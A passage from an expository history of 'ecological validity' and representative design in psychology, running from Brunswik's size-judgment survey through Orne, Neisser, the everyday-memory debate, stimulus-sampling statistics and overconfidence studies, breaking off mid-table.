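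A correlation of .99 still allows for sizable errors here, because her largest object was about 100,000 times the size of her smallest. Brunswik used logarithms throughout, so doubling counts the same at any size. A sample of about a hundred normally distributed cases usually spans five standard deviations, and hers spanned five powers of ten, so one standard deviation was roughly one power of ten. The unrounded correlation of .987 leaves a typical error of about 0.16 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.4. She might judge a one-meter table to be 1.4 meters long, or 70 centimeters. Her worst estimates were off by a factor of three or four. Among the 59 objects longer than 10 centimeters, where the range was narrower, the correlation was .95.

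The correlation between real size and image size fell much further, from .70 for all 93 objects to .14 for the 59 larger ones. The small objects had produced most of the correlation. People can't comfortably focus on things much closer than about ten inches, so even a pinhead held close usually casts a small image. A larger object can be near or far, so the size of its image is almost no guide to its real size.

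These figures also allow a check on what a factorial experiment would have done to the student's world. Image size depends only on real size and distance, and in logarithms it is simply one minus the other:

log(image) = log(size) − log(distance)

Among the 59 larger objects, image size correlated at .14 with real size and at −.34 with distance. Given the equation, those two numbers imply a correlation of nearly .9 between real size and distance. She tended to see big things from far away, as most people do. In a factorial experiment that correlation would be zero, and with the same spread of sizes and distances, image size would correlate with real size at about .7 instead of .14. An observer who went by image size alone would therefore judge size fairly well in the experiment but very poorly in the student's day. These calculations start from rounded figures, but small changes in them don't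 affect the conclusion.

Brunswik used the same 93 situations to check other laboratory findings. The results supported his own principle that perceived size is a compromise between real size and image size, so that people slightly underestimate distant objects compared with near ones. They also supported Weber's law, by which errors in judging length grow in proportion to the length. The vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length, did not appear. The data showed a slight trend the other way, but this is weak evidence because they included only 25 vertical lengths and 57 horizontal ones.

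Most of the findings Brunswik checked held up. In 1940 he had also run a more conventional experiment, with cubes of chosen sizes at chosen distances around a room, and found a correlation of .97 between real and judged size. A skeptic could reasonably say that the survey had taken a great deal of work to confirm what everyone knew, and Brunswik himself called the working time "almost inordinate". But he argued that nobody could have known beforehand which findings would hold up. Laboratory measures of size constancy had ranged from almost none, in a dark room, to more than complete, in a corridor with a shiny floor, where people slightly overestimated the size of distant objects. Each result was correct for its own conditions, but none showed which conditions were typical.

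The survey has the opposite fault to the studies Brunswik criticized, because it covered 93 situations but only one person. He knew this, so he had the experimenter make estimates too, and hers correlated with real size at .993. Even with two people, Brunswik could say only that they were "certainly not atypical".

### What the critics said

At a 1941 symposium, Brunswik disagreed with Hull and Lewin over whether psychology should look for strict laws, and the answer affects whether it needs to sample situations. If a law holds everywhere, one clean experiment is enough to show it, which is why physicists don't sample falling bodies. Lewin's ideal was a single pure case with all the relevant conditions known. By Hammond's account, Hull thought that anyone who settled for laws of probability must have given up. Hammond adds that psychologists abandoned Hull's theory of learning some twenty-five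 years later because it had so little to do with how animals learn in their natural surroundings. This doesn't settle the argument, since a theory can fail for reasons unrelated to the method behind it.

The survey contains a better answer to Hull. The equation for image size is a strict law, and it held in all 93 situations. But the equation alone isn't enough to determine how useful image size is as a guide to real size. That also depends on how sizes and distances are related in a person's surroundings, which researchers can learn only by observing those surroundings.

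According to Hammond, prominent psychologists openly challenged Brunswik's ideas on only one other occasion, at a 1953 conference on the unity of science in Berkeley, and largely at his own invitation. *Psychological Review* later printed Brunswik's paper from the exchange, *Representative design and probabilistic theory in a functional psychology* (Brunswik, 1955), with his critics' responses and his reply. Otherwise, Hammond writes, the reaction was mostly scorn that never reached print.

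Hammond sorts the resistance into two objections. The practical one is that researchers can list people and draw from the list at random, but nobody has a list of situations. Brunswik's survey partly answers this because it sampled a student's time. A researcher can interrupt her at any moment of the day, and each interruption yields a situation.

Hammond's answer was to imitate pollsters, who don't know every voter but do know that age and income matter, and make sure their sample has the right mix. A psychologist who runs rats through mazes would first need a theory of what matters in a rat's surroundings. Brunswik's theory was that routes to food are usually unreliable, and he built his 1939 maze around it. Hammond also expected technology to help, since a researcher can replay real radar recordings to weather forecasters. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative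 Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, accordingly count both drawing stimuli at random from the environment and creating stimuli that preserve its properties as representative design.

The other objection is that experiments don't need to generalize. Many experimenters only want to know whether a hypothesis holds under the conditions that test it, not whether it holds outside the laboratory. Hammond called this an impasse and asked only that authors declare which kind of claim they are making. That seems fair, but it obliges experimenters to keep their conclusions within the claim they declared. An experimenter can test a theory with two faces, but that test doesn't justify concluding that people can't judge character from faces.

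### Mixed designs

Brunswik knew that few colleagues would go as far as he had. He wrote that full representative design would require new mathematics and larger research projects than experimental psychology had yet seen. He expected mixed designs to become more common, and most of his own studies were mixed. In the soldier study, for example, the faces varied naturally, but Brunswik held clothing and posture constant.

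His drawings of faces were another mixture. He and Reiter varied the forehead, eyes and mouth factorially, with three levels of each, giving 27 combinations. The nose had two variables with three levels each, a grid of nine possible noses. They left out two at opposite corners of the grid so that the two variables were correlated, as in real noses. Combining the remaining seven noses with the 27 other combinations made 189 drawings. The standard analysis for factorial experiments requires data in every cell of the grid, so when Jarrett and a colleague analyzed the noses years later, they had to fill the two empty cells with an invented neutral score.

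Brunswik also described a looser method called canvassing, in which researchers test a principle in scattered situations. In 1939, for example, Mohrmann tested whether people can judge how loud a sound is at its source, regardless of distance. He used speech, dance music, a metronome, an explosive noise and a pure tone. This is better than using the tone alone, but he did not sample the five sounds from a larger set.

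Brunswik reserved the letter *N* for a true sample and used *M* for a collection, however large, so his 189 drawings were an *M*. Their results could apply to other judges, but extending them to real faces was a matter of plausibility, and a different mouth or some added hair might have changed the results.

### Who decides which situations count

Representative design assumes that there is a population of situations to sample from. Brunswik recognized that the physical world has no definite distribution of sizes, because one can measure an object, part of it, or the gap between it and the next. He therefore defined the population in relation to the organism. The sizes that a particular person attends to do have a distribution, and in the student's case their logarithms were normally distributed.

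This makes the population real but not unique, since a carpenter attends to different things than a student does. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary, as the drop from .70 to .14 and the sky in Seidner's photographs show. Neither figure is wrong, and researchers can't use statistics to decide which objects to include.

Sampling moments at random also weights each situation by how often it occurs, but rare situations can matter most. A pilot spends very little of his life landing, so a random sample of his moments might include no landings, even though the depth test was for landing. Nastase and colleagues concede that natural sampling can leave too few rare events to analyze. The researcher has to decide to oversample landings because of what is at stake.

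Hammond's advice to sample by theoretically important variables has a different weakness. It requires the researcher to know beforehand what matters, which is often what the study is meant to find out. If the theory has missed a variable, the sample may miss it too. Random sampling protects against this, but only within the situations the researcher can reach, which in Brunswik's case were those in one student's daily life.

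Pollsters face the same choice when they decide whether to sample all adults or likely voters. They decide by asking what the poll is for, and critics can argue that they chose wrongly. Representative design also depends on the researcher's judgment, but it requires the researcher to state the population so that others can dispute it. Brunswik's 46 soldiers, for example, were all the members of one training unit, not a random sample from a larger group. His standard error of .09 therefore applies to other soldiers only if that unit was typical of them, which the study could not show.

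## How the term came to mean realism (1960s to 2020s)

Around 1960 the psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. He needed a task that unhypnotized people would refuse or soon give up. His group gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, took away their watches and told them to keep working until the experimenter came back. The volunteers were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, cards told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Most still carried on for hours, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar.

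Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, concluded that people in experiments try to be good subjects. They look for hints about what the experimenter hopes to find and act on them, often without realizing it. He called these hints demand characteristics. By his own account the work was highly informal, with three or four people in each group. But if he was right, some findings would not appear outside an experiment, because they depend on people knowing they are in one.

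In a footnote, Orne defined ecological validity as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations" and credited that sense to Brunswik. But Brunswik had used the term for the correlation between a cue and the thing it signals, and he called what Orne described ecological generality. Orne seems to have used the first term for the second idea.

The footnote may be the first loose use of the term in print. Orne kept using the term this way, and in 1970 he put it in a title, *Hypnosis, Motivation, and the Ecological Validity of the Psychological Experiment*. It is unclear how many people learned the term from him. Other authors had cited the 1962 paper more than 740 times by the time he looked back on it in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), but most of them were presumably interested in demand characteristics, not the footnote.

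Hammond (1978), Brunswik's champion, dated the change later. He wrote in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution* that psychologists had kept Brunswik's two ideas apart until 1974, and listed more than twenty works that used the terms correctly. That date is at least twelve years too late, and his own examples of misuse included Orne's 1970 title. But he was probably right that the loose meaning became common in the mid-1970s. In 1974 James Jenkins, in his presidential address to the experimental psychologists of the American Psychological Association, urged them to connect their laboratory work to the "ecologically valid problems of everyday life". Others soon wrote of ecologically valid experiments, results and theories.

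### Neisser and Bronfenbrenner

Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, did most to make the loose meaning popular. He may have met it in Orne's 1962 paper, since Orne had thanked him for comments on it. In *Cognition and Reality* (1976), Neisser complained that psychologists studied the mind with abstract, disconnected materials, such as images shown for a fraction of a second. He wrote that the idea of ecological validity reminds psychologists that an artificial experiment "may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways", and that its results may then be irrelevant to what they want to explain.

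This is more a warning than a definition, since it doesn't specify which differences are crucial. Neisser mentioned that Brunswik had coined the term and had used it slightly differently, but he didn't explain either usage, and Hammond thought this emptied the concept of meaning.

Urie Bronfenbrenner was also unhappy with the experiments of his day, which in his field often placed young children in strange rooms for short periods. In 1977 he wrote that his colleagues seemed to call a study ecologically valid if it took place in a natural setting and used everyday objects and activities. He rejected this definition as too simple and scientifically unsound. Validity usually means that a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure, and a natural setting doesn't ensure that.

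By his own definition, a study is ecologically valid if the setting, as the subjects experience it, has the properties the investigator assumes. This differs from realism because it depends on what the investigator is trying to study and gives more weight to the subjects' view of the setting than to an observer's.

In 1973 Orne discussed experiments in which people complied with requests that looked likely to hurt a research assistant. The participants assumed, correctly, that the experimenters had taken precautions. Such a study would fail Bronfenbrenner's test if the investigator believed that the participants thought they were doing harm, however convincing the props were, but it would pass if the investigator wanted to know how far people trust experimenters.

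To apply the definition, an investigator has to find out what the subjects believed, and Orne had already explained why this is difficult. Suppose an experimenter has planted actors among the participants. Afterwards, he is tempted to ask a participant whether she noticed them in a way that invites her to say no. She suspects that noticing would spoil her results and wants to have been useful, so she says no. Orne called this a pact of ignorance.

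Hammond strongly objected. He said Bronfenbrenner had ignored three decades of research in claiming that the term had no accepted definition, and that Bronfenbrenner's own version had lost all connection with Brunswik's. He also pointed out that Brunswik's concept fit the usual sense of validity, since a cue is like a test score and its ecological validity is how well it measures the thing it signals. Hammond's criticism is fair as history, but researchers can still ask Bronfenbrenner's question of any experiment, and Brunswik's correlation doesn't answer it.

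### Mundane realism and Gibson's ecology

Psychologists already had a term, mundane realism, for what many people now call ecological validity. In 1968 the social psychologists Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith used it to mean how similar an experiment is to situations that people are likely to meet outside the laboratory. Later writers distinguish it from psychological realism, which is how similar the mental states and processes in an experiment are to those in comparable tasks elsewhere. Orne's experiment with apparently dangerous requests had little psychological realism as a study of aggression, because the participants felt that everyone was safe.

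Both terms describe a procedure, and neither implies that its results will generalize. Beechey (2022), in *Ecological Validity, External Validity, and Mundane Realism in Hearing Science*, argues that hearing researchers have come to treat realism and generalizability as the same thing. They bring everyday conditions into the laboratory in the hope that their results will generalize, then speak as if the results do.

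The other source of confusion is James Gibson, whose *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* appeared in 1979. He and Brunswik both thought that psychologists should study an animal's surroundings as carefully as the animal itself. But Brunswik thought perceivers have to infer what is out there from unreliable cues, whereas Gibson thought they perceive it directly, including the possibilities for action it offers, which he called affordances. A firm, smooth surface affords walking, running or dancing to a person, but a rough one full of obstacles doesn't.

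Gibson knew Brunswik's work well. In a review that Dhami and colleagues quote, he wrote that Brunswik was asking experimenters to rethink their fundamentals, and called it "an onerous demand". Later writers have nevertheless merged the two men's ideas. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* (2022), for example, credits Brunswik with introducing ecological validity and Gibson with developing it into its modern form. The paper illustrates that form with a textbook definition about studies whose conditions resemble the natural setting. But Gibson's approach is a theory of perception, and someone could accept all of it without having any view on how lifelike an experiment should be.

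### The dispute over everyday memory

Neisser started the loudest argument about ecological validity, over memory research, with his opening address at the first International Conference on Practical Aspects of Memory in 1978. He said that a century of laboratory work had discovered very little, and that some of its firmest laws would be obvious to a child in kindergarten, such as the law that people remember more when they study for longer. In his view, psychologists had neglected practical questions, such as why people forget appointments or can't remember their early childhood. They also used materials that hardly exist outside the laboratory, like lists of unrelated words, so he thought their results were unlikely to apply to ordinary life.

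Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, doubt that Neisser's famous address started the movement credited to it. It opened a conference with almost a hundred presentations, many on topics that Neisser said nobody studied, including eyewitness testimony and remembering to do things. The movement may also have grown because governments and companies were becoming less willing to pay for basic research, which gave psychologists a reason to choose topics with obvious uses. By 1988 Neisser said that an interesting question about memory now had a good chance of attracting researchers, and that laboratory research had gone through its own revolution.

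In 1989 Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder replied with "The bankruptcy of everyday memory". Their charges were much like those Neisser had made against laboratory research. The study of everyday memory, they wrote, had produced no powerful new theories, no new principles and no better methods. They compared Neisser to a chemist who gives up test tubes and burners to take notes on yeast in a bakery. Chemists learned how dough rises by isolating substances under controlled conditions, and Banaji and Crowder saw no reason why psychology should be different.

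The comparison is unfair to Neisser. In 1976 he wrote that he wanted experimenters to study the variables that matter in ordinary life, not just the ones that are easy to manage. He added that this would not mean an end to laboratory experiments. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, nobody held the position that Banaji and Crowder attacked by the late 1980s, though Neisser had invited the misunderstanding by dismissing so much research in 1978.

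*American Psychologist* printed replies in 1991. Most contributors thought the two kinds of research complemented each other, and the memory researcher Endel Tulving called the dispute "little more than a tempest in the teapot". He expected people to forget it quickly, but they kept arguing through the 1990s. Meanwhile, surveys of published studies found that most research in both camps still took place in laboratories.

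The more useful question is whether results from artificial experiments carry over, and in memory research some clearly do. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus found that a list of nonsense syllables takes fewer repetitions to relearn than to learn the first time, even after the learner has completely forgotten it. Just over a century later, Bahrick and Phelps found the same with the names of celebrities that people had once known. In 1897 Jost had people repeat a list of syllables 24 times. Those who spread the repetitions over 12 days recalled three times as much as those who did all 24 in three days. Later researchers found broadly similar benefits of spacing with foreign vocabulary, spelling and multiplication in school, lectures on statistics, and post office workers learning to type postcodes.

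Studies in natural settings can also fail to produce useful results. To study how well people remember their intentions, several researchers asked them to telephone or post a card on certain days. But if a call doesn't come, the researcher can't easily tell whether the person forgot or didn't bother, and if it does come, the person may have used a calendar as a reminder. When a study can't show what caused its results, it is unclear what can be generalized from them.

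From cases like these, Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that ecological validity has two parts. Representativeness is whether a study presents a phenomenon in a form and context like those of everyday life, and generalizability is whether its results explain what happens there. Their "representativeness" differs from Brunswik's because it is close to realism and doesn't require sampling. They consider generalizability more important, so they count Jost's experiment as ecologically valid even though it used nonsense syllables. They admit that their definition leaves ecological validity little different from external validity, and wonder whether psychologists should have brought the term back in the 1970s at all.

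They also concede that there are few examples like Jost's, partly because researchers seldom test their laboratory findings elsewhere. The successes show that an unrealistic experiment can yield a general result, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the failures in the same way.

Douglas Mook had questioned whether experiments need to generalize at all. His 1983 article, "In Defense of External Invalidity", argued that experimenters often want to test what a theory predicts under particular conditions, not to predict what happens outside the laboratory. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's research, in which infant monkeys could choose between two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied the milk. Monkeys don't meet such mothers in the wild, but the theory that infants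 love their mothers for providing food predicted that these infants would prefer the one with milk, and they didn't.

This argument is strong for experiments that refute a theory but weaker when the theory's prediction succeeds, because several theories may predict the same result in the laboratory and different results elsewhere. Someone who uses the surviving theory to explain how children attach to their parents also has to check that it holds for children.

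### Hammond, Schmuckler and Araújo

Hammond thought the loose meaning would do lasting damage, because psychologists can't build on earlier work if each generation gives an established term a new meaning, and they end up reinventing the ideas they have lost. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who believed in experiments, also objected to how the term was used. In 1978 he complained that people were invoking ecological validity to belittle experiments, and that careless use was turning the term into a cliché.

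Hammond's main example of the damage was research on illusory correlation, the tendency to see a connection where there is none or only a weak one. In 1967 Chapman showed people pairs of words, and they remembered related pairs, such as "bacon" and "eggs", as appearing more often than neutral pairs. He and a colleague then paired symptoms with signs from psychological tests, and concluded that clinicians make massive errors of this kind when diagnosing patients. Other psychologists called the result ominous.

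Hammond replied that the people in these experiments had seen both things and only had to remember how often they appeared together. A clinician has to infer something invisible, such as a patient's anxiety, from something visible. Hammond granted that memories of past cases may contribute to such a judgment, but objected that the experimenters had tested memory and drawn conclusions about judgment. He blamed this partly on their neglect of Brunswik's concepts. His objection is a good one, but it doesn't depend on the term "ecological validity".

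Mark Schmuckler, writing about research on infants in 2001, tried to make the loose meaning more precise. He noticed that in the absence of criteria, critics can raise ecological validity against almost any experiment. He proposed judging three things separately:

- the stimuli, or what people see and hear
- the task, including the behavior that the researcher records
- the setting of the research

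Suppose a researcher visits babies at home, shows them a film of a stranger's face and records how long they look. The setting is natural, the film is a substitute for a real visitor, and looking is something babies do anyway, though rarely at a screen while a researcher times them. Judging the setting, the stimulus and the behavior separately makes a criticism easier to answer, because the critic has to say which one is at fault, but it doesn't show whether the fault affects the result. In the same journal, David Lewkowicz complained that psychologists still had no objective way to judge whether one stimulus was more ecologically valid than another.

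The confusion appeared even in the journal *Ecological Psychology*, which in 2005 published an article by Rogers, Kadar and Costall on whether a driving simulator had ecological validity, meaning whether people drove in it as they do on roads. Araujo, Davids and Passos (2007), in *Ecological validity, representative design, and correspondence between experimental task constraints*, objected that this was a question about representative design. They also wanted to use Gibson's ideas to measure how closely experimental conditions correspond to those outside the experiment, so that researchers could defend their generalizations with more than an impression of similarity.

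### Whether anyone can measure "natural"

Holleman and colleagues take up Lewkowicz's complaint. Many researchers place the laboratory at the artificial, simple end of a scale and the "real world" at the natural, complex end. Some would rate the stimuli, task and setting on this scale and combine the ratings into a score. Holleman and colleagues object that nobody knows how to measure naturalness or complexity.

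Psychologists were already arguing in the 1890s about whether animals behaved naturally in experiments. Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch to get food, and found that they escaped faster after several trials. Wesley Mills replied that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally, so the experiments revealed nothing about their normal behavior. Thorndike answered that Mills had not identified any specific problem with the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." He regarded Mills's approach as uncritical observations and anecdotes.

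Thorndike was asking for the right thing. Mills could have named the behavior he cared about, such as how cats find food around a house, and then explained how a small box would change it. This comparison doesn't need a general scale of naturalness. Holleman and colleagues' argument rules out such a scale, but researchers can still compare an experiment with a particular situation.

"Complex" is no easier to define. Vision scientists often use Gabor patches, blurred stripes that a short formula describes exactly. The scientist considers a patch simpler than a photograph of zebras, but a person in a brain scanner finds the zebras familiar and the patches odd, and boring after many trials. Physicists and computer scientists have several measures of complexity, and the results depend on how much detail the description includes. Psychologists seldom use any of these measures, and sometimes call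 a thing complex only because they don't understand it yet.

Holleman and colleagues would also rather drop the phrase "real world". Their example is a study of where people look while baking a cake with a partner. The participants rarely looked at each other, and the researchers wrote that they couldn't say how much people look at their partners in any given "real-world interaction". Nobody could, because there are many kinds of real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues suggest studying attention during cake-baking, in waiting rooms and at garage sales, and then asking what they have in common. This follows Hammond, who wrote in 1998 that there is "no such thing as a 'real-world'" until someone defines its properties.

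Studying activities in particular contexts risks producing an endless list of small findings, each true of one activity. Researchers hope that comparing contexts will reveal some general principles, but that depends on choosing contexts that differ in important ways, and nobody has a theory of which differences matter.

### How people use the term now

Engineers now use the term too. For *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* (2025), Pinson, Janowski and Gross searched the publications of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, in November 2024. They found 118 papers with "ecological validity" in the title or abstract and sorted them by what their authors meant by the term.

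| What the authors meant | Papers |
|---|---|
| Term appears only in the title or abstract | 44 |
| Term appears in the text without a definition | 37 |
| Mundane realism | 15 |
| External validity | 11 |
| Realism and external validity together | 4 |
| Brunswik's sense, or close to it | 4 |
| Psychological realism | 2 |
| Bronfenbrenner's definition | 1 |

More than two thirds of the papers never defined the term. Pinson and colleagues warn that many of the definitions they found were badly worded, so they may have misjudged what some authors meant. They are most concerned about the papers that combine realism with external validity, because this suggests that a more realistic experiment must produce more general results.

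They propose replacing "ecological validity" with "mundane realism" or "external validity". Separating the two ideas is sensible, but engineers may not adopt the new terms. "Mundane realism" appeared in only 16 IEEE publications, compared with 1,625 for "ecological validity". Changing the terms also wouldn't supply the missing evidence. As Pinson and colleagues say, showing external validity requires comparing data from the laboratory with data from outside it, which are often unavailable.

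### In defense of the loose meaning

Hammond accepted that people are free to use "ecological validity" however they like in ordinary language, but argued that scientists give words special definitions and rely on each other to keep to them. Most psychologists, however, had probably never learned the usage he was defending. Sixty years after Orne's footnote, a writer who used the term only in Brunswik's sense would mislead most readers unless he explained what he meant.

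The loose meaning also describes a real problem, which is that results can depend on people knowing they are in an experiment. Orne needed a term for this, and "ecological validity" drew attention to it more effectively than "ecological generality" had.

Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, goes further and argues that both uses are legitimate because they are connected. In his view, the validity of an experiment's cues, in Brunswik's sense, determines how well its results generalize. Orne's apparently dangerous requests fit this view. Signs of danger usually mean danger outside the laboratory, but they didn't in those experiments, and the participants knew it, so their behavior is weak evidence of how people respond to danger elsewhere.

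Kihlstrom has identified one important reason why laboratory results fail elsewhere, but "determines" is probably too strong. An experiment could keep every cue as reliable as it is in life and still fail to generalize, for instance because the participants were all students. And Jost's finding about spaced repetition carried over to post office workers, even though nonsense syllables are not a cue to anything.

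*Ecological validity of cost-effectiveness models of universal HPV vaccination*, a plan for reviewing mathematical models of the vaccine's costs and benefits, gets the term's history wrong but the method right. It traces the demand for ecological validity to Brunswik's representative design, the confusion Hammond complained about. But it also makes two points Brunswik would have agreed with, that valid conclusions require representative sampling of both people and situations, and that researchers must first specify the situation they have in mind.

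## What changed when experimenters sampled their materials (1973 to 2020s)

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs. She picks 20 of each, times 50 people on all 40 words, and finds that they recognize the nouns faster. With the usual statistical test she can judge whether she would probably find the difference again with another 50 people, but not whether she would find it with another 40 words, even though her conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general.

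In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call a factor random if its members represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only members of interest. Psychologists treated people as random and words as fixed, but wrote as if they had sampled both. This was Brunswik's double standard in statistical terms. In a 2012 blog post reprinted as *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Thom Baguley traces the point back to a 1964 paper by Coleman.

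Clark's remedy was to analyze the data twice and combine the results. The researcher first averages over words, so that each person has one score per condition, and computes a statistic called F1, which compares the effect with its variation across people. She then averages over people and computes F2, which compares it with the variation across words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

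If F1 and F2 are both 6, each passes the usual threshold of about 4 for samples of this size. But min F′ is only 3, so the researcher can't claim that the effect would hold for new people and new words together.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tried these statistics on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended, which at the customary rate of 5% would mean a false positive in at least half of all experiments with no real effect. But min F′ was much too strict when the words differed little from each other.

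Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's paper profoundly affected how language and memory researchers analyzed their data. The effect wasn't always the one Clark wanted, because many researchers reported F1 and F2 separately and claimed a result if both were significant, a rule that the example with two sixes would pass. In seminar slides on the debate, Schuurman (2011) summarizes Raaijmakers's conclusion that this rule is always unfounded.

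### The error of a mean over people and stimuli

The same reasoning applies to faces, voices, photographs and logic problems. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, break each response into parts. Suppose judges rate photographs for likability. A rating depends on how generous the judge is, how likable the person in the photograph looks to most people, how this judge reacts to this particular face, and noise. If every judge rates every photograph, the standard error of the overall average is

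√( σ²P / nP + σ²S / nS + σ²R / (nP × nS) )

Here nP is the number of people judging and nS the number of stimuli. σ²P is the variance between judges, σ²S the variance between stimuli, and σ²R the remaining variance, including the particular reactions. The formula holds because the variances of independent parts add, and averaging over *n* cases divides a variance by *n*. It combines the two margins of error that Brunswik calculated separately for his soldiers.

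If judges and stimuli each have a variance of 1 and there is no residual variance, the standard error with 300 judges and four photographs is √(1/300 + 1/4), or about .50.

| Judges | Stimuli | Standard error | Standard error if the researcher counts only judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | .50 | .06 |
| 30,000 | 4 | .50 | .006 |
| 300 | 100 | .12 | .06 |
| 30,000 | 100 | .10 | .006 |

As in Brunswik's soldier study, adding judges does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the photographs. The last column does not show this uncertainty, because four unusually likable faces raise every judge's average by the same amount and so do not affect the differences between judges.

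The table depends on the assumption that stimuli vary as much as judges do. If the standard deviation between photographs were .1 instead of 1, four photographs would add an error of only .05, and a researcher with 300 judges could reasonably use only four. But she can't know how much photographs vary until she has tried a fair number.

Most experiments compare two conditions, and how much uncertainty the materials add depends on whether both conditions use the same ones. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which people categorize faces that a computer has altered to look either more typically White or more typically Black. Each face appears in both versions, so its peculiarities cancel out in the comparison, and the faces add uncertainty only to the extent that the effect of the alteration varies from one face to another. If the researcher instead uses photographs of real White and Black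 people, those peculiarities don't cancel out, and any difference between the two sets of faces could come from race or from the particular people photographed.

### One child and one adult

By the late 1980s, studies of how much jurors believe child witnesses contradicted each other. Some found that people believed young children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that people believed six- to eight-year-olds more. In these studies, an actor of each age gave the same scripted testimony on video, so the researchers reasoned that only age could explain a difference in credibility.

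Most earlier studies of child witnesses' credibility had filmed one child and one adult. Wells, Turtle and Luus instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and showed each witness to seven different mock jurors, 294 in all. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies' contradictory results are roughly what one would expect.

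Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that studies like the earlier ones have a sample size of one, however many jurors take part. They also think these studies have a more basic problem than limited generalization. A researcher who films one child measures the effect of age mixed with the effect of that child's voice and manner, and can't separate them, so she hasn't measured the effect of age even in a narrow setting.

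Even with two children and two adults on film, a researcher has a one in three chance of finding a clean-looking difference between age groups that don't differ. The four witnesses can rank in six equally likely orders of child and adult, and in two of these both children come out ahead of both adults or the reverse. With enough jurors, the false difference will be statistically significant.

A study that compares one child with one adult can also find the opposite of the truth. Wells and Windschitl worked out an example in which adults are more credible on average, but the two distributions overlap by about half. The child is more credible in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. With an overlap of 71%, the figure is 23%. Larger samples of jurors make this error more likely, because they can make the wrong result statistically significant.

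It is odd that psychologists overlooked this, since they know about sampling. Wells and Windschitl tested them by e-mailing a made-up study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. In the study, 88% of people helped the man and 57% helped the woman, and the invented researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking matters. Half the readers saw the askers described as "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", and the other half saw their names, Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Wells and Windschitl then asked readers to list the study's flaws. Fewer than 15% of faculty members who read about accomplices mentioned that the study needed more men and women asking for directions, compared with 63% of those who read the names. Among graduate students the figure rose from under 10% to 46%, while undergraduates hardly noticed the flaw in either version.

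Only 48 faculty members replied, so the percentages are rough. The survey also used a single invented study, though by Wells and Windschitl's own reasoning this is forgivable, since only the labels differed between the two versions. Their explanation is that a category such as "male" seems uniform in a way that "people with names of several syllables" does not, so nobody thinks to ask which man the researcher used.

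### Better statistics, and what they can't fix

Clark's two analyses were clumsy, and computers have made a better method practical. A mixed model analyzes individual responses instead of averages, and estimates how much people and stimuli vary, both in their overall level and in the size of the effect. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) showed with simulations that a model which lets people and stimuli differ only in their overall level can produce "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

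In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained that researchers still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite numerous warnings. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues found the same risk of false positives in research on how well people judge their own memories. Wolsiefer and colleagues found it in tests of implicit attitudes, where a significant result may fail to replicate with a different but comparable set of pictures. Baguley thought it unfair to call ignoring stimulus sampling a basic error, since the problem is subtle and the statistics needed to solve it are far from basic.

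Raaijmakers and colleagues objected that experimenters don't pick words at random, but match the nouns and verbs for length and frequency or rotate the same words through every condition. This removes most of the bias in F1, so they argued that F1 is enough if experimenters do it carefully. Matching does make it less likely that a difference comes from some accident of the words. But the effect may still be larger for some words than for others, and F1 can't detect that because it analyzes people alone.

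None of these methods identifies the population that the stimuli came from. A mixed model treats 40 hand-picked words as if they were a random sample. If the way a researcher chooses materials biases the result, adding more materials chosen the same way makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Research on overconfidence had this problem.

### Selected and sampled questions

Rome is farther north than New York, but many people guess New York because its climate is colder. Climate is a good guide for most pairs of cities, so trusting it isn't foolish. This pair makes a good quiz question because it is an exception.

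In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities is larger, and had them rate their confidence in each choice from 50% to 100%. People were usually too sure, and many psychologists concluded that overconfidence was a general flaw in human judgment. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting proposed another explanation in *Psychological Review*. They argued that people pick a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and base their confidence on how often that cue is right in their environment. If people have learned this rate well, their confidence will match their accuracy on a representative sample of questions, but not on a set chosen to be tricky.

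They gave 80 German students two sets of questions. The first set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from all West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selected questions | 53% | 67% | 14 points too confident |
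| 300 pairs of sampled cities | 72% | 71% | 1 point too cautious |

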